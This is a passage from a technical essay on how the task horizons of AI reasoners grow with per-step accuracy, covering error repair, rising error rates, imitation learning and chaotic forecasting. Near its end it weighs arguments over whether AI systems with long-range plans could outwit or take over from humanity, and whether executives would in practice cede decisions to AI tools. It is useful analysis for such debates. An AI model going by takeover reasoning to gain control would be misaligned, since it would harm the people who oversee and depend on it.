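Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary because they come closest to what people care about, but so far they don't identify one scale either. METR's time horizons rose from about one hour to about five during 2025 and 2026. Over roughly the same period, METR's studies of software engineers found productivity effects ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, the latter with many caveats, while AI companies' revenue grew roughly exponentially. Productivity depends on how well people use the tools, and revenue depends on how many people buy them, so neither isolates the value of a longer horizon. A more direct test would be to record how much customers pay for tasks of each length, and how much they would pay for tasks they would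 commission if a reliable worker existed.

### When rivals compete

Competition can make accuracy valuable even when it adds little to the value of the work itself. Suppose two insurers sell the $1,000,000 policy to the same group of carefully chosen customers. One can pick customers with a 1% chance of claiming, so it must charge at least $10,000 to break even. The other can pick customers with a 0.9% chance and breaks even at $9,000. The second insurer can charge $9,900, take every customer, and still make $900 on each policy, even though its greater accuracy lowers the cost of a policy by only $1,000.

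Horizons can compete in the same way. Suppose two reasoners, A and B, work through the same kind of endless chain, and whichever goes longer without an error wins. At each step, A wins if A is right and B is wrong, and B wins if the reverse happens. If both are right they carry on, and if both are wrong they start again. The odds that A wins are therefore

(p_A × ε_B) / (p_B × ε_A) = (A's odds of a right step) / (B's odds of a right step).

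This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model of contests, which Lewis explains in connection with chess Elo ratings. In that model each player has a strength, and doubling it doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. Here, a reasoner's strength is its odds of getting a step right, so the difference between two reasoners' logits determines each one's chance of winning. A reasoner with one more nine of accuracy than its rival therefore wins about 91% of races, whether the two accuracies are 99.9% and 99% or 99.99% and 99.9%.

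If reasoner A's horizon is 10% longer than B's, A wins a single race only about 52% of the time, but has about a 93% chance of winning the majority of a thousand races. A small advantage becomes decisive when luck averages out over many trials, or when buyers can see which reasoner is more reliable and all choose that one. Lewis describes a similar pattern in football, where the best players are only slightly faster or stronger than other professionals but win a hugely disproportionate share of the championships and money.

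If the contest has a fixed length, however, even a large advantage can stop mattering. Suppose each player makes 50 moves, the first to make an error loses, and the game is a draw if neither makes one. When one player is 90% accurate per move and the other 99%, fewer than 1% of games are draws. When their accuracies are 99.9% and 99.99%, about 95% are. Lewis says something similar has happened in computer chess, where the best engines would draw endlessly from the usual starting position. Organisers of engine tournaments therefore start games from positions that favour one side, so that the stronger engine has a chance to show its advantage.

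## What changes when errors are uneven, linked or repairable

Real chains depart from the formula pⁿ in several ways. Some only change the error rate in the formula, so each extra nine of per-step accuracy still lengthens the horizon about tenfold. Others change the shape of the curve, so an extra nine can lengthen the horizon a hundredfold or hardly at all.

### Errors in a few key tokens

Most tokens in a long answer are easy. Almost any model writes "America" after "the United States of", but the first digit of a calculated total may well be wrong. If only k of the n tokens can go wrong, the exponent in the formula is k, so a longer answer is more likely to contain an error only if it has more of these tokens.

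Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, base a reply to LeCun on this. They separate key tokens, which depend on distant context or knowledge of the world, from the rest, which grammar and nearby text largely settle. With an error rate for each group, the formula becomes

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

They put the key tokens at 5% to 10% of the total. Confining errors to these tokens changes very little by itself. Suppose 9% of tokens are key, 1% of those go wrong, and the others never do. An answer of 1,000 tokens then has 90 chances to fail and is correct about 40% of the time. LeCun's formula gives nearly the same result, 41%, using the average error rate of 0.09% over all tokens. If the share of key tokens is fixed, the chance of a correct answer still decays exponentially with length.

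The argument therefore needs a second hypothesis, that k grows more slowly than n. Arbuzov and colleagues reason that even a book-length argument involves only a bounded number of critical decisions. They consider logarithmic growth, square-root growth and a fixed maximum for k. The table gives the 50% horizon in tokens for an example of each, assuming the easy tokens are always right.

| Number of key tokens in n tokens | Horizon if 1% of key tokens go wrong | Horizon if 0.1% go wrong |
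|---|---|---|
| 9% of n | 766 | 7,698 |
| √n | 4,757 | 480,000 |
| 10 × ln(n) | 989 | about 10³⁰ |
| Never more than 50 | No limit | No limit |

If the number of key tokens grows with the square root of the text's length, cutting their error rate tenfold multiplies the horizon by a hundred. The easy tokens must also become almost perfect as the text gets longer. If their error rate stayed at one in 100,000, the horizon could never exceed about 69,000 tokens, however few key tokens there were.

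The evidence for unevenness is much better than the evidence for slow growth. The 9% figure comes from *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which compared a model's prediction of each token from the whole preceding text with its prediction from a short stretch, such as the last 64 tokens. In a collection of government reports, the longer text made the correct token more than seven times as probable for fewer than 10% of tokens. If that share is constant, k grows in proportion to n. The share also measures dependence on distant text, not error. When Fang and colleagues select key tokens for scoring models, they exclude those that are hard to predict even with the full text, although a model may well go wrong at some of them.

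The share also depends on the threshold used. In almost every setting that *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) covers, more than 40% of tokens became at least slightly easier to predict when the context doubled. Key tokens chosen this way may also not be the important ones in a chain of reasoning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. Fang and colleagues found that perplexity on key tokens tracks scores on long-document tests very closely. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tried the same measure on different styles of step-by-step reasoning. Key-token perplexity correlated less well with the effectiveness of each style (0.60 to 0.62) than ordinary perplexity did (0.82), perhaps because the chains were too short to depend much on distant text.

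Arbuzov and colleagues also cite a method that discards 99% of a model's stored context and loses less than 1.5% of its accuracy, which they think is possible only if k is bounded. But even if a model can discard most of its past context, each further step can still introduce a new error.

A more direct approach is to look for the tokens at which answers start to fail. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven small models each write one solution to each of 230 mathematics problems. They restarted each solution 64 times from successive token positions and recorded how often the restarts reached the right answer. A *cliff token* is one at which that success rate drops sharply. For example, one model factorising 1,092 wrote a second 7 where a 3 belonged, and most continuations from there failed. Of the 1,610 solutions, 358 contained at least one cliff token. Among Llama-3.1-8B's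 failed solutions to grade-school problems, restarting just before the first cliff token gave the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 23% when restarting just after it.

So failure concentrates at a few tokens, but the model isn't always uncertain when it chooses them. In Qwen3-8B's solutions, 48% of the cliffs were tokens that the model chose with near certainty. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) describes a different group as forks in the reasoning: the small minority of high-entropy tokens, where the model gives several possible next tokens a substantial probability.

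None of this shows how the number of dangerous tokens grows with length, and on ordinary problem sets, harder problems also tend to have longer solutions. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so slow growth is still a hypothesis about why long answers stay coherent.

### Easy and hard tasks together

Error rates can also differ between tasks. Suppose half the tasks in a set have a per-step error rate of 0.1% and the other half have 5%. Within each task, the rate is constant and any error makes the task fail.

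| Steps | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Pooled success | Success if every task had the average rate, 2.55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 59.9% | 79% | 77% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 0.6% | 46% | 7.6% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | about 0% | 18% | about 0% |

The pooled hazard rate starts at 2.55% and falls to about 0.13% by the hundredth step, because almost all the hard tasks have failed by then and nearly all the survivors are easy. Each task's hazard rate is constant, though the pooled figures alone might suggest that the reasoner gets more reliable as it goes along. The changing mix of tasks would also give a Weibull curve fitted to such data a shape parameter below 1.

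This is also the simplest case of linked errors, since mistakes cluster in the hard tasks. For a given average accuracy, clustering lets more chains finish without an error, because more of the mistakes fall in chains that would have failed anyway. A tester who raised the average step accuracy to the 100th power would predict 7.6% success at 100 steps, but the true figure is 46%.

The tenfold rule still holds if error rates fall by the same factor on every task. The pooled 50% horizon is about 57 steps, and cutting the error rates on both easy and hard tasks tenfold raises it to about 575. But progress may also be uneven. A tenfold cut on the easy tasks alone raises the horizon to only about 92 steps, and the same cut on the hard tasks alone raises it to about 281.

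The usual rule for converting between success rates does not hold for this mixture. The 90% horizon is about 4 steps, which is 7.5% of the 50% horizon instead of the usual 15%, because a few early failures on hard tasks are enough to bring success below 90%. The 20% horizon is about 916 steps, whereas a constant rate would put it at about 130. An agent with a given 50% horizon may therefore succeed less often on short tasks, and more often on very long ones, than the constant-rate formula implies.

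### When errors can be repaired

Whether a first error changes the chance of later ones matters only if the reasoner can recover from the first, because otherwise the chain has already failed.

Suppose a reasoner is always either on track or off track. At each step, it leaves the track with probability e if it is on it, and returns with probability r if it is off it. In the long run it must leave as often as it returns, so e times the share of time on track equals r times the share off track. Therefore

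share of time on track = r/(e + r).

If each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error and a 20% chance of repairing an existing one, the chance of being on track falls to about 96% after ten steps, then settles at 95%. Without repair, fewer than 1% of chains would still be on track after 500 steps.

As long as the repair rate r is larger than the error rate e, there is no 50% horizon. The odds of being on track are r/e. If those odds are 20, a tenfold cut in the error rate raises them to 200, which raises the share on track from 95% to 99.5%. This modest gain is the same for chains of practically every length. Doubling the repair rate improves the odds as much as halving the error rate.

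Miranda proposes this two-state chain as the alternative to LeCun's formula, (1 − e)ⁿ. LeCun's argument is supposed to favour energy-based models, which score whole answers, over models that write one token after another. Miranda thinks it is more useful to compare a token-by-token model with and without a verifier. A verifier such as the proof-checking program Lean can reject a bad step, and the model can then go back and try another. To test the two theories, Miranda would fit both to success rates at different lengths, with a constant success rate as a baseline, but has not reported results.

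The two-state chain is too generous because it treats every error as repairable. A real agent may delete a file, send a payment or submit its answer while off track. Suppose each step off track also has a 2% chance of making the damage permanent. The agent then repairs 20 of every 22 errors, or 91%, before the damage becomes permanent. Exponential decay returns, but the 50% horizon is about 750 steps, compared with 69 if every error were fatal.

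More generally, if a reasoner catches and repairs a share q of its errors in time,

fatal error rate = e × (1 − q).

With a per-step error rate e of 1%, the horizon is about 693 steps when the share of errors caught and repaired, q, is 90%, and about 6,931 when q is 99%. That tenfold gain is the same as the gain from making ten times fewer errors. Adding a checker, such as a test suite or a second model, can therefore extend the horizon as much as improving accuracy does. Each percentage point added to q also adds more steps when q is already high.

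A chain with more states can describe an agent's work in more detail. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits one to records of agents' runs, with states for activities such as planning or reading a tool's output, and two final states for success and failure. On runs not used in the fitting, the chain's predictions of the share that would succeed within a given number of steps were off by at most 5.3 percentage points. But those runs came from controlled simulations, and the paper leaves real runs on software and customer-service benchmarks for future work.

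### How often models recover

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) that reasoning models usually recover from planted errors. They took 600 mathematics problems that nine open-weight models could all solve, cut each model's reasoning short at one of five points, added a wrong step and let the model continue. On nearly all the problems, most continuations still reached the right answer. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even with five wrong steps inserted, when they could do some reasoning of their own between those steps.

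Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait". When another model first rewrote the reasoning in a more confident style, expressions of doubt became less common and accuracy fell. Recovery also took extra text. A planted wrong step made the reasoning 9% to 32% longer for eight of the models and almost five times as long for the ninth.

Planted errors are probably easier to repair than natural ones, because a different model had written the wrong steps and the reasoner already knew how to solve the problems. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examines failures that arose in models' own reasoning. After at least one detected failure, models that think at length before answering got 23% of the problems right on a visual puzzle benchmark and 46% on a visual mathematics benchmark. Without a detected failure, both these models and ordinary ones got 96% to 99% right.

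Models also differ in how often they recover. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) inserted distracting passages into the reasoning of four small models, which recovered between 61% and 88% of the time on average. All four did worst when the distraction came at the very beginning. Von Recum and colleagues gave their weakest model's damaged reasoning to a much stronger model to finish. The stronger model recovered on 97% of problems, compared with 65% for the weakest model. Better models therefore seem to have both a lower e and a higher r. If so, a forecast based only on their lower error rate understates how much further they can go.

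Errors that have persisted for a while are less likely to be repaired than fresh ones, whereas the two-state chain assumes a constant repair rate. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) sampled models' provisional answers as they worked. When a wrong answer had stayed the same over recent samples, a little more reasoning corrected it 10% of the time for a Qwen3 model and 5% for a DeepSeek model. When the wrong answer had kept changing, the figures were 31% and 28%.

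This matters because the odds of being off track equal e multiplied by the average number of steps that an error lasts. Suppose that 80% of errors have a 30% chance of repair per step and the other 20% have a 5% chance. Using the average repair rate of 25%, the simple formula gives a reasoner that is on track 96% of the time. The true figure is 94%, and the 20% of errors that are harder to repair account for 60% of the time off track. If even a small share of errors were never repaired, the reasoner would eventually be off track for good.

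An agent also has to notice an error before it can repair the error. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, inserted faults into the tools that six models used on 24 tasks. When a tool returned an explicit error message, the agents treated it as a problem 91% of the time. When it returned a plausible wrong value, they did so 59% of the time. When the call had worked, they still reported a problem 27% of the time. Asking two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference.

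If the agents repaired every error they noticed and every missed error was fatal, those detection rates would lengthen the horizon about elevenfold for loud errors but only 2.4-fold for quiet ones. If 80% of errors were loud and 20% quiet, more than half of the missed errors would be quiet, so better handling of error messages would soon stop helping.

Noticing an error doesn't guarantee repairing it. Across all kinds of fault, Kraishan's agents reached the same end state as in a fault-free run 56% of the time, whether or not they had noticed the fault. Among faults of the same kind, noticing was associated with somewhat better recovery. In *Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces* (2026), which studies questions about images, a retry after a correctly detected error fixed it about 51% of the time. If every retry had that same chance, three retries would leave 12% of detected errors unrepaired,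 so q could not exceed 88% even with perfect detection, and getting to 99% would take seven. Later retries would probably succeed less often, because the errors that remain are the harder ones to fix.

### Error rates that rise along the chain

Repairing errors can remove any limit on the planning horizon, whereas an error rate that rises along the chain can cap it. The rate may rise because a model loses track of its earlier work, or because its own mistakes accumulate in the text it reads, an effect called self-conditioning.

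Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose that the error rate at step d is

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L.

Here ε₀ is the base error rate, L is roughly the number of steps over which the model can keep usable track of its own work, and γ governs how fast errors grow. To get the chance of m correct steps, one adds up the error rates. The base rates sum to mε₀. The rising part sums to γ/L times 1 + 2 + … + m, which is γm(m + 1)/(2L). Therefore

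P(success) ≈ e^(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1)/(2L)).

The exponent now contains the square of the length. Writing s for γ/L, the increase per step, and treating m(m + 1) as m², the 50% horizon is

H = (√(ε₀² + 2s × ln 2) − ε₀) / s.

For OpenAI's GPT-4o, Guo and colleagues use ε₀ = 0.02, γ = 0.15 and L = 150. With these values, the error rate starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, which gives a horizon of 22 steps.

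| Base error rate | Horizon if the rate stays constant | Horizon if it rises by 0.1 points per step |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 | 22 |
| 0.2% | 346 | 35 |
| 0.02% | 3,465 | 37 |
| 0 | No limit | 37 |

The first tenfold cut in the base error rate adds 13 steps to the horizon, and the second adds two. With slope s, the horizon can't exceed 1.18/√s, or 37 steps here, however small the base rate gets. Only a smaller slope raises that limit, and a tenfold cut in s raises it by a factor of just 3.2. Cutting both the base rate and the slope tenfold lengthens the horizon from 22 steps to 99.

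The model fits the accuracies that Guo and colleagues report on permutation puzzles, in which items are swapped into a target order. Accuracy fell from 78% at depth 10 to 34% at depth 30, whereas a constant error rate would have reduced it to only 47%. Mixing easy and hard puzzles can't explain the faster fall, because mixing makes the pooled hazard rate decline with depth.

However, the length of the puzzle might explain it. The models had to find a shortest solution as well as carry it out, and finding one gets harder as the solution gets longer. The first step of a thirty-move puzzle may therefore be more likely to go wrong than that of a ten-move puzzle, even if errors don't become more likely along the way. Measurements inside open-weight models give some independent support to the idea that errors become more likely as reasoning continues, because attention became steadily more spread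 out.

### Claims of an intrinsic limit

Guo and colleagues conclude that the limit is architectural, and that beyond about 20 to 30 exact steps a model should hand the work to a tool. They also prove a bound on how many distinct states a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, can track, but that bound is too loose to produce this limit. In their GPT-4o example, it allows about 2^11,275 states, while following 16 items through 50 steps requires distinguishing only about 2^2,212 possible histories. The limit comes from the assumed rise in the error rate and from the assumptions that errors are fatal and that the model uses no tools.

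Guo and colleagues estimate that the horizon also grows with model size, from about 20 steps for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to 28 for models with 70 to 72 billion. They argue that training can't remove the limit, since further training on ideal solutions helped very little. They give the gain as 3.2% in the paper and 0.9 percentage points in their conference slides. The result comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and 5,000 examples, and they acknowledge that larger experiments are needed to tell whether the limit comes from the model's capacity or a shortage of data.

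Resets would raise the ceiling as well. Suppose the model writes down its exact position every ten steps and starts fresh from that note, so its error rate drops back to the base. With the GPT-4o slope, the error rate then averages 0.55 percentage points above the base, and the ceiling rises from 37 steps to 126. More frequent resets would raise it further, provided the notes are correct.

In Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, resets are the main recommendation. Liao compares the model's state when a conclusion is true with its state when the conclusion is false, and assumes that every step makes the two harder to tell apart by at least a fixed factor η, which is less than 1. After t steps, the model's advantage over guessing is then at most ηᵗ times what it was at the start. It falls below any chosen threshold τ by the length

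L* = (1/γ) × ln(ρ₀/τ),

where ρ₀ is the initial advantage and γ, unrelated to the γ above, is −ln(η).

The result follows in a couple of lines from the assumption, but Liao acknowledges that the assumption has not been shown to follow from the architecture. There is good reason to doubt it, because a language model adds to its text without erasing what came before, so the original question remains available until the context window is full. Liao defines the advantage by what the best possible reader could infer from the model's state. If that state includes the question, and the question determines the answer, the advantage does not shrink from one step to the next. A real model may use old text badly, but then the loss depends on the model and can shrink with training. If η rose from 0.99 to 0.999, L* would become ten times longer, following the usual tenfold rule.

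Liao's experiments with real models don't test the assumption closely. GPT-4o and a small Gemma model explored more of a text-based game with periodic resets and a rule against repeating moves than without them. But the experiments stored each model's choice for a given room and set of options and reused it. An agent without the extra rules would therefore make the same choice each time it returned to the same situation, which makes loops much more likely.

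*Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) instead assumes that an error's influence on later queries shrinks by a constant factor each time. If the factor is 0.7, less than 5% of the influence remains after nine queries. Under this assumption, the total distortion over T queries does not grow exponentially, and with high probability it stays within a margin of its expected value that grows only as √T. Because distortion is a matter of degree, this result is much more reassuring for a summary that can tolerate small inaccuracies than for a calculation that one wrong digit would ruin.

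## Planning with a predictive model whose errors grow

Each step in a chain of sums is either right or wrong, whereas a forecast can be slightly wrong. A planner that uses one forecast as the starting point for the next carries the error forward. For example, a car that has drifted ten centimetres towards the kerb hasn't crashed, but its next steering decision starts from the wrong place. How much further a more accurate planner can plan ahead depends on how quickly such errors grow and how much harm they do.

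### Copying an expert

The simplest way to teach a machine by example is *behaviour cloning*. An expert performs a task, and the learner trains to predict the expert's action in each situation. Let ε be the chance that the learner picks a wrong action in the situations the expert encounters, and let T be the number of steps. When the learner performs the task, its own actions determine which situations it encounters. A learner that has only seen cars driving in the middle of the lane has no example of how to get back from the edge.

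Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost can therefore grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose every step off course costs 1 and the learner never recovers from its first mistake. When mistakes are rare, each step has a chance of about ε of being the first one. A mistake at step one spoils all T steps, a mistake at step two spoils T − 1, and so on, so the expected cost is about

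ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

The general upper limit is εT², about twice as high, because the errors may all occur at the start, where they do the most damage.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a learner trained to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but which later has to work from its own previous output. With an error rate of 0.1% and a sequence of 100 items, the learner would make 0.1 mistakes on average if errors did not affect later predictions, but the paper's formula gives 4.7.

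If the total cost, εT², must not exceed a limit C, the longest acceptable task is T = √(C/ε). Cutting the error rate ε tenfold therefore makes the longest acceptable task only √10, or about 3.2, times longer.

The chance of finishing without any mistake is still (1 − ε)ᵀ, and the horizon for finishing without one remains proportional to 1/ε. The square root appears because the acceptable number of spoiled steps is fixed, while each mistake in a longer task spoils more steps. If the acceptable number were instead a fixed share of the task, such as 5% of its steps, then εT² = 0.05T, and a tenfold cut in errors would again allow a task ten times as long.

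### Learning from one's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then attempts the task, and the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached. The learner adds these examples to its training data, retrains on all of it, and repeats the process. The data soon include the situations that follow the learner's own mistakes.

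The extra cost is then at most about uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself meets, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a car drifts within its lane, u is small because an expert can correct it in a few steps, but if the car drives off a bridge, no expert can help and u may be as large as T. DAgger therefore removes the quadratic growth only for tasks in which recovery is possible.

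The table shows the longest task with an expected extra cost of at most 10, taking u = 5.

| Error rate | If cost grows as εT² | If cost grows as uTε |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32 steps | 200 steps |
| 0.1% | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
| 0.01% | 316 steps | 20,000 steps |

The comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because the learner has to handle a wider range of situations than the expert meets and may make more errors in them. DAgger also needs an expert who will keep answering questions, and its guarantee requires a number of training rounds that grows roughly in proportion to T. In tests on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., it did better than earlier methods.

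*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain copying can also avoid the quadratic growth. The older analysis starts from n demonstrations and a per-step error rate of about c/n, where c reflects how many different policies the learner might have to choose between. It multiplies this rate by T, the number of steps where the learner can err, and by T again for the damage an error can do, giving cT²/n.

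Foster and colleagues instead looked at the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the task. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the two follow the same path until their first disagreement. The chance of a disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, so the bound needs no extra term for the learner's drift into unfamiliar situations. Foster and colleagues proved that training with *log loss*, the standard method for language models, keeps this chance at about c/n for tasks of any length. A disagreement can lead to at most T errors, so the total is about cT/n. For a fixed number of errors, ten times as many demonstrations allow a task ten times as long, instead of 3.2 times.

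The εT² result still holds if all we know about a learner is its per-step error rate. Foster and colleagues' result describes what to expect from a given amount of training, and it requires that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. If the learner has a separate policy for each step, c grows with T and the quadratic growth returns. In the worst case, it also returns when the expert acts partly at random. This matters for language models because people don't always continue the same text in the same way.

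In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall, as a share of the possible reward, did not grow with the length of the task. Tests on text generation gave mostly similar, though less clear, results. So the drift away from human text that Razied blamed for language models' failures is possible but not inevitable.

### Planning with a learned model

An agent can also learn a model of how the world responds to its actions, often called a *world model*, and use it to search for a good plan. To look several steps ahead, it feeds each predicted state back into the model. If the model mispredicts the next state with probability ε, the probability that the simulation has diverged from reality after t steps is at most tε.

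Planners commonly count a reward t steps away at γᵗ of its full value, where the *discount factor* γ is below 1. The planner then looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. If no reward exceeds 1, the error in the estimated value of a plan is at most

ε × (γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …) = εγ/(1 − γ)².

This is 90ε at γ = 0.9 and 9,900ε at γ = 0.99. As with copying, the possible error grows roughly with the square of the horizon, so cutting ε to a tenth lets the planner look about 3.2 times as far ahead with the same possible error in value.

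A planner doesn't have to look as far ahead as its task extends. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, asked how far it should look when it has estimated its model from limited data. Write L for the horizon over which the task counts rewards, h for the planner's own horizon, and E for the uncertainty that comes from limited data. With rewards of at most 1 per step, their bound becomes

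loss ≤ (L − h) + 2h²E.

The first term is the loss from planning too few steps ahead, which falls as h increases. The second is the loss from using an inaccurate model, which rises with h. If we treat E as fixed, although it also increases somewhat with h, the sum is smallest at h = 1/(4E). A planner whose model has a tenth of the uncertainty should therefore look ten times as far ahead, until h reaches L. But E shrinks only in proportion to the square root of the number of samples, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data.

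The bound indicates the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. With E fixed, whenever the bound favours a horizon shorter than L, it allows a loss of at least half the available reward. The experiments are more persuasive. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 small random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions, and estimated models from between 5 and 50 short sequences of random actions. The tasks used a discount factor of 0.99, but planning with a much lower one gave better results. The best value averaged less than about 0.65, which corresponds to looking roughly three steps ahead, and it rose with the amount of data.

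Their explanation is *overfitting*, in which a method fits accidents of its data. A planner that maximizes only the next reward doesn't use predictions of later states, so errors in them can't affect its choices. As its horizon lengthens, more policies could be the best, depending on how the world works. In a problem with ten states and two actions, the number can rise from one to at least 256. With so many candidates, some will look good only because of errors in the model.

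The same thing happened when the planner had a perfect simulator but could run only a limited number of simulations. In a game about collecting rocks, an intermediate planning depth scored best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

This is why many systems use short *rollouts*, or simulated runs. They simulate a few steps from a state they have observed, act, observe the result and plan again. Suppose a model with a 0.1% error rate per step simulates a thousand steps in one run. Even if every step after the first error is also wrong, the run will contain at most about 500 wrong steps on average. A hundred runs of ten steps, each starting from a real observation, will contain at most about 5.5 in total. However, the planner then needs some other way to judge what happens after step ten, such as a learned estimate of how promising a state is.

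### Chaotic systems

In the models above, the expected damage grows in proportion to T or T². In a chaotic system, a small error multiplies. An initial error δ becomes δe^(λt) after time t, where λ, the *Lyapunov exponent*, measures how fast nearby states move apart. The forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerance, so its horizon is

(1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error).

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, so λ is about 0.35 per day. Each tenfold cut in the initial error then adds ln(10)/λ, or 6.6 days, to the horizon. The table compares this rule with the other two, starting all three from a ten-day horizon.

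| Error relative to the start | Horizon proportional to 1/ε | Horizon proportional to 1/√ε | Errors double every two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| 1/10 | 100 days | 32 days | 16.6 days |
| 1/100 | 1,000 days | 100 days | 23.3 days |
| 1/1,000 | 10,000 days | 316 days | 29.9 days |

At this doubling time, forecasters must cut the initial error by 29% for each extra day of useful forecast, and by a factor of 32 for ten extra days. Better instruments and computers can deliver such gains for a long time, but to double the horizon, forecasters must square the ratio of the tolerance to the initial error.

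Each tenfold cut in error may add less time to the forecast than the one before. The formula assumes that errors of all sizes double at the same rate, but small eddies in the air change faster than whole weather systems. If the first cut added 6.6 days and each later one added half as much as the previous one, all the cuts together would add no more than about 13 days.

An imperfect model also introduces new errors at every step. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, derive a horizon for this case, which they apply to reasoning by language models:

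N ≈ (1/2λ) × ln(1 + Ψ(e^(2λ) − 1)/σ²).

σ² is the variance of the new error at each step, and Ψ is the total variance the reasoner can tolerate. With λ = 0.1 and Ψ equal to 100 times σ², the horizon is about 16 steps. Making σ² ten times smaller raises it to 27, and another tenfold cut raises it to about 39. Each tenfold cut adds nearly the same number of steps unless λ is so small that errors barely multiply. Li and colleagues describe the horizon as inversely proportional to the noise, but their formula implies this only when λ is that small.

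They assume that errors in a language model's reasoning multiply in this way. Their evidence includes a test of seven models on hard mathematics problems, in which searching through longer sequences of steps helped at first and then reduced accuracy. Many kinds of accumulating error would produce that pattern, so the result doesn't show that the growth is exponential. They again propose a reset. When the model's attention becomes too spread out, it summarises its work and continues from only the summary and the original question.

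### Whether long-range planning gives AI an edge

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman use the limits of prediction to answer the fear that AI systems with long-term goals could outwit humanity. They argue that such systems should be compared with people who have their own AI tools for short tasks, and that the long-term planners would dominate only if looking far ahead gave them a large advantage.

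Barak and Edelman doubt that it would. Errors in forecasting a complex system grow the further ahead one forecasts, until the forecast is no better than a simple rule, such as the seasonal average. Beyond that point, more data and skill don't improve it. Intelligence is most useful for questions that are neither easy nor hopeless. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI engineers to do much better than unaided human engineers, but AI chief executives to have a much smaller advantage over human ones, if any.

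Barak and Edelman's main example is weather. The charts they reproduce show that forecasts improved greatly as technology advanced, but accuracy still falls steeply with each day ahead. Their evidence about people is weaker. On Swedish army tests, heads of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. They infer that long-range decisions depend less on cognitive skill. But firms also choose executives for experience, charisma and other qualities, which lowers the average score of those chosen even if intelligence helps every one of them.

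They also point out that compounding makes long-range planning hard to learn. If an agent receives a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the share of attempts that earn any reward falls exponentially with the task's length. This seriously hinders learning purely by trial and error, but an agent may not need to learn that way. A LessWrong commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay noted that language models are trained only to predict the next word and still learn a good deal about how events unfold over long periods.

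Vanessa Kosoy argued in the same discussion that the essay misapplies chaos theory. The standard result, that a system's starting point eventually becomes useless for predicting its state, applies to systems confined to a limited range of states. Wealth and technology have grown for a long time and are still far from any ceiling. A planner can therefore start from slow processes such as these and work back to what it should do now, even if the details in between are unpredictable. Barak replied that simple rules already capture most of the predictable part, and that the rest is noise in the long run. They disagree about whether there are long-range patterns that only a very capable forecaster could find. Examples such as the Sun shining for billions more years don't settle this, because everyone can predict them equally well.

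Other critics accept that the horizon grows slowly but argue that the advantage can still be large. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy may win because of that day, and a slightly better forecast of prices can make a trader rich. The formula partly supports them. If errors double every two days, a forecaster with a tenth of a rival's initial error sees 6.6 days further, whether the rival sees five days ahead or fifty, though this lead is a smaller share of the longer horizon. But neither forecaster has any advantage in predicting an event a year away, and Barak and Edelman's argument is about plans that span a year or more.

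An agent can steer a chaotic system without predicting it far ahead. A cyclist can't forecast how the bicycle will lean in ten minutes, but stays upright by constantly correcting the lean. If errors double every two days and the agent measures and corrects them daily, they grow by only 41% between corrections. The agent can then stay near its target for years, even though a forecast made at the start would be useless within weeks. But it must have enough influence to make the corrections. Nobody has that much influence over the weather, and in business or politics, rivals will resist the corrections.

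Steering weakens the claim that long-range goals require long-range forecasts, but it also helps the people on Barak and Edelman's side of the comparison, who can use short-term AI tools to make the same frequent corrections. Another LessWrong commenter doubted that those people would still be in charge. A human executive can read perhaps a thousand pages of reports a day, a tiny fraction of what a large company records. If AI tools analyse the rest, the executive may in practice be leaving nearly every decision to them.

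## Experiments on chains of simple steps

Success can fall with chain length faster than pⁿ, more slowly, or at the same rate, depending on how errors behave. To test which happens in practice, an experimenter needs a chain of about equally hard steps, so that only the length changes. The experimenter can then use single-step accuracy to predict success on the whole chain, and any gap between the prediction and the result must come from the chaining.

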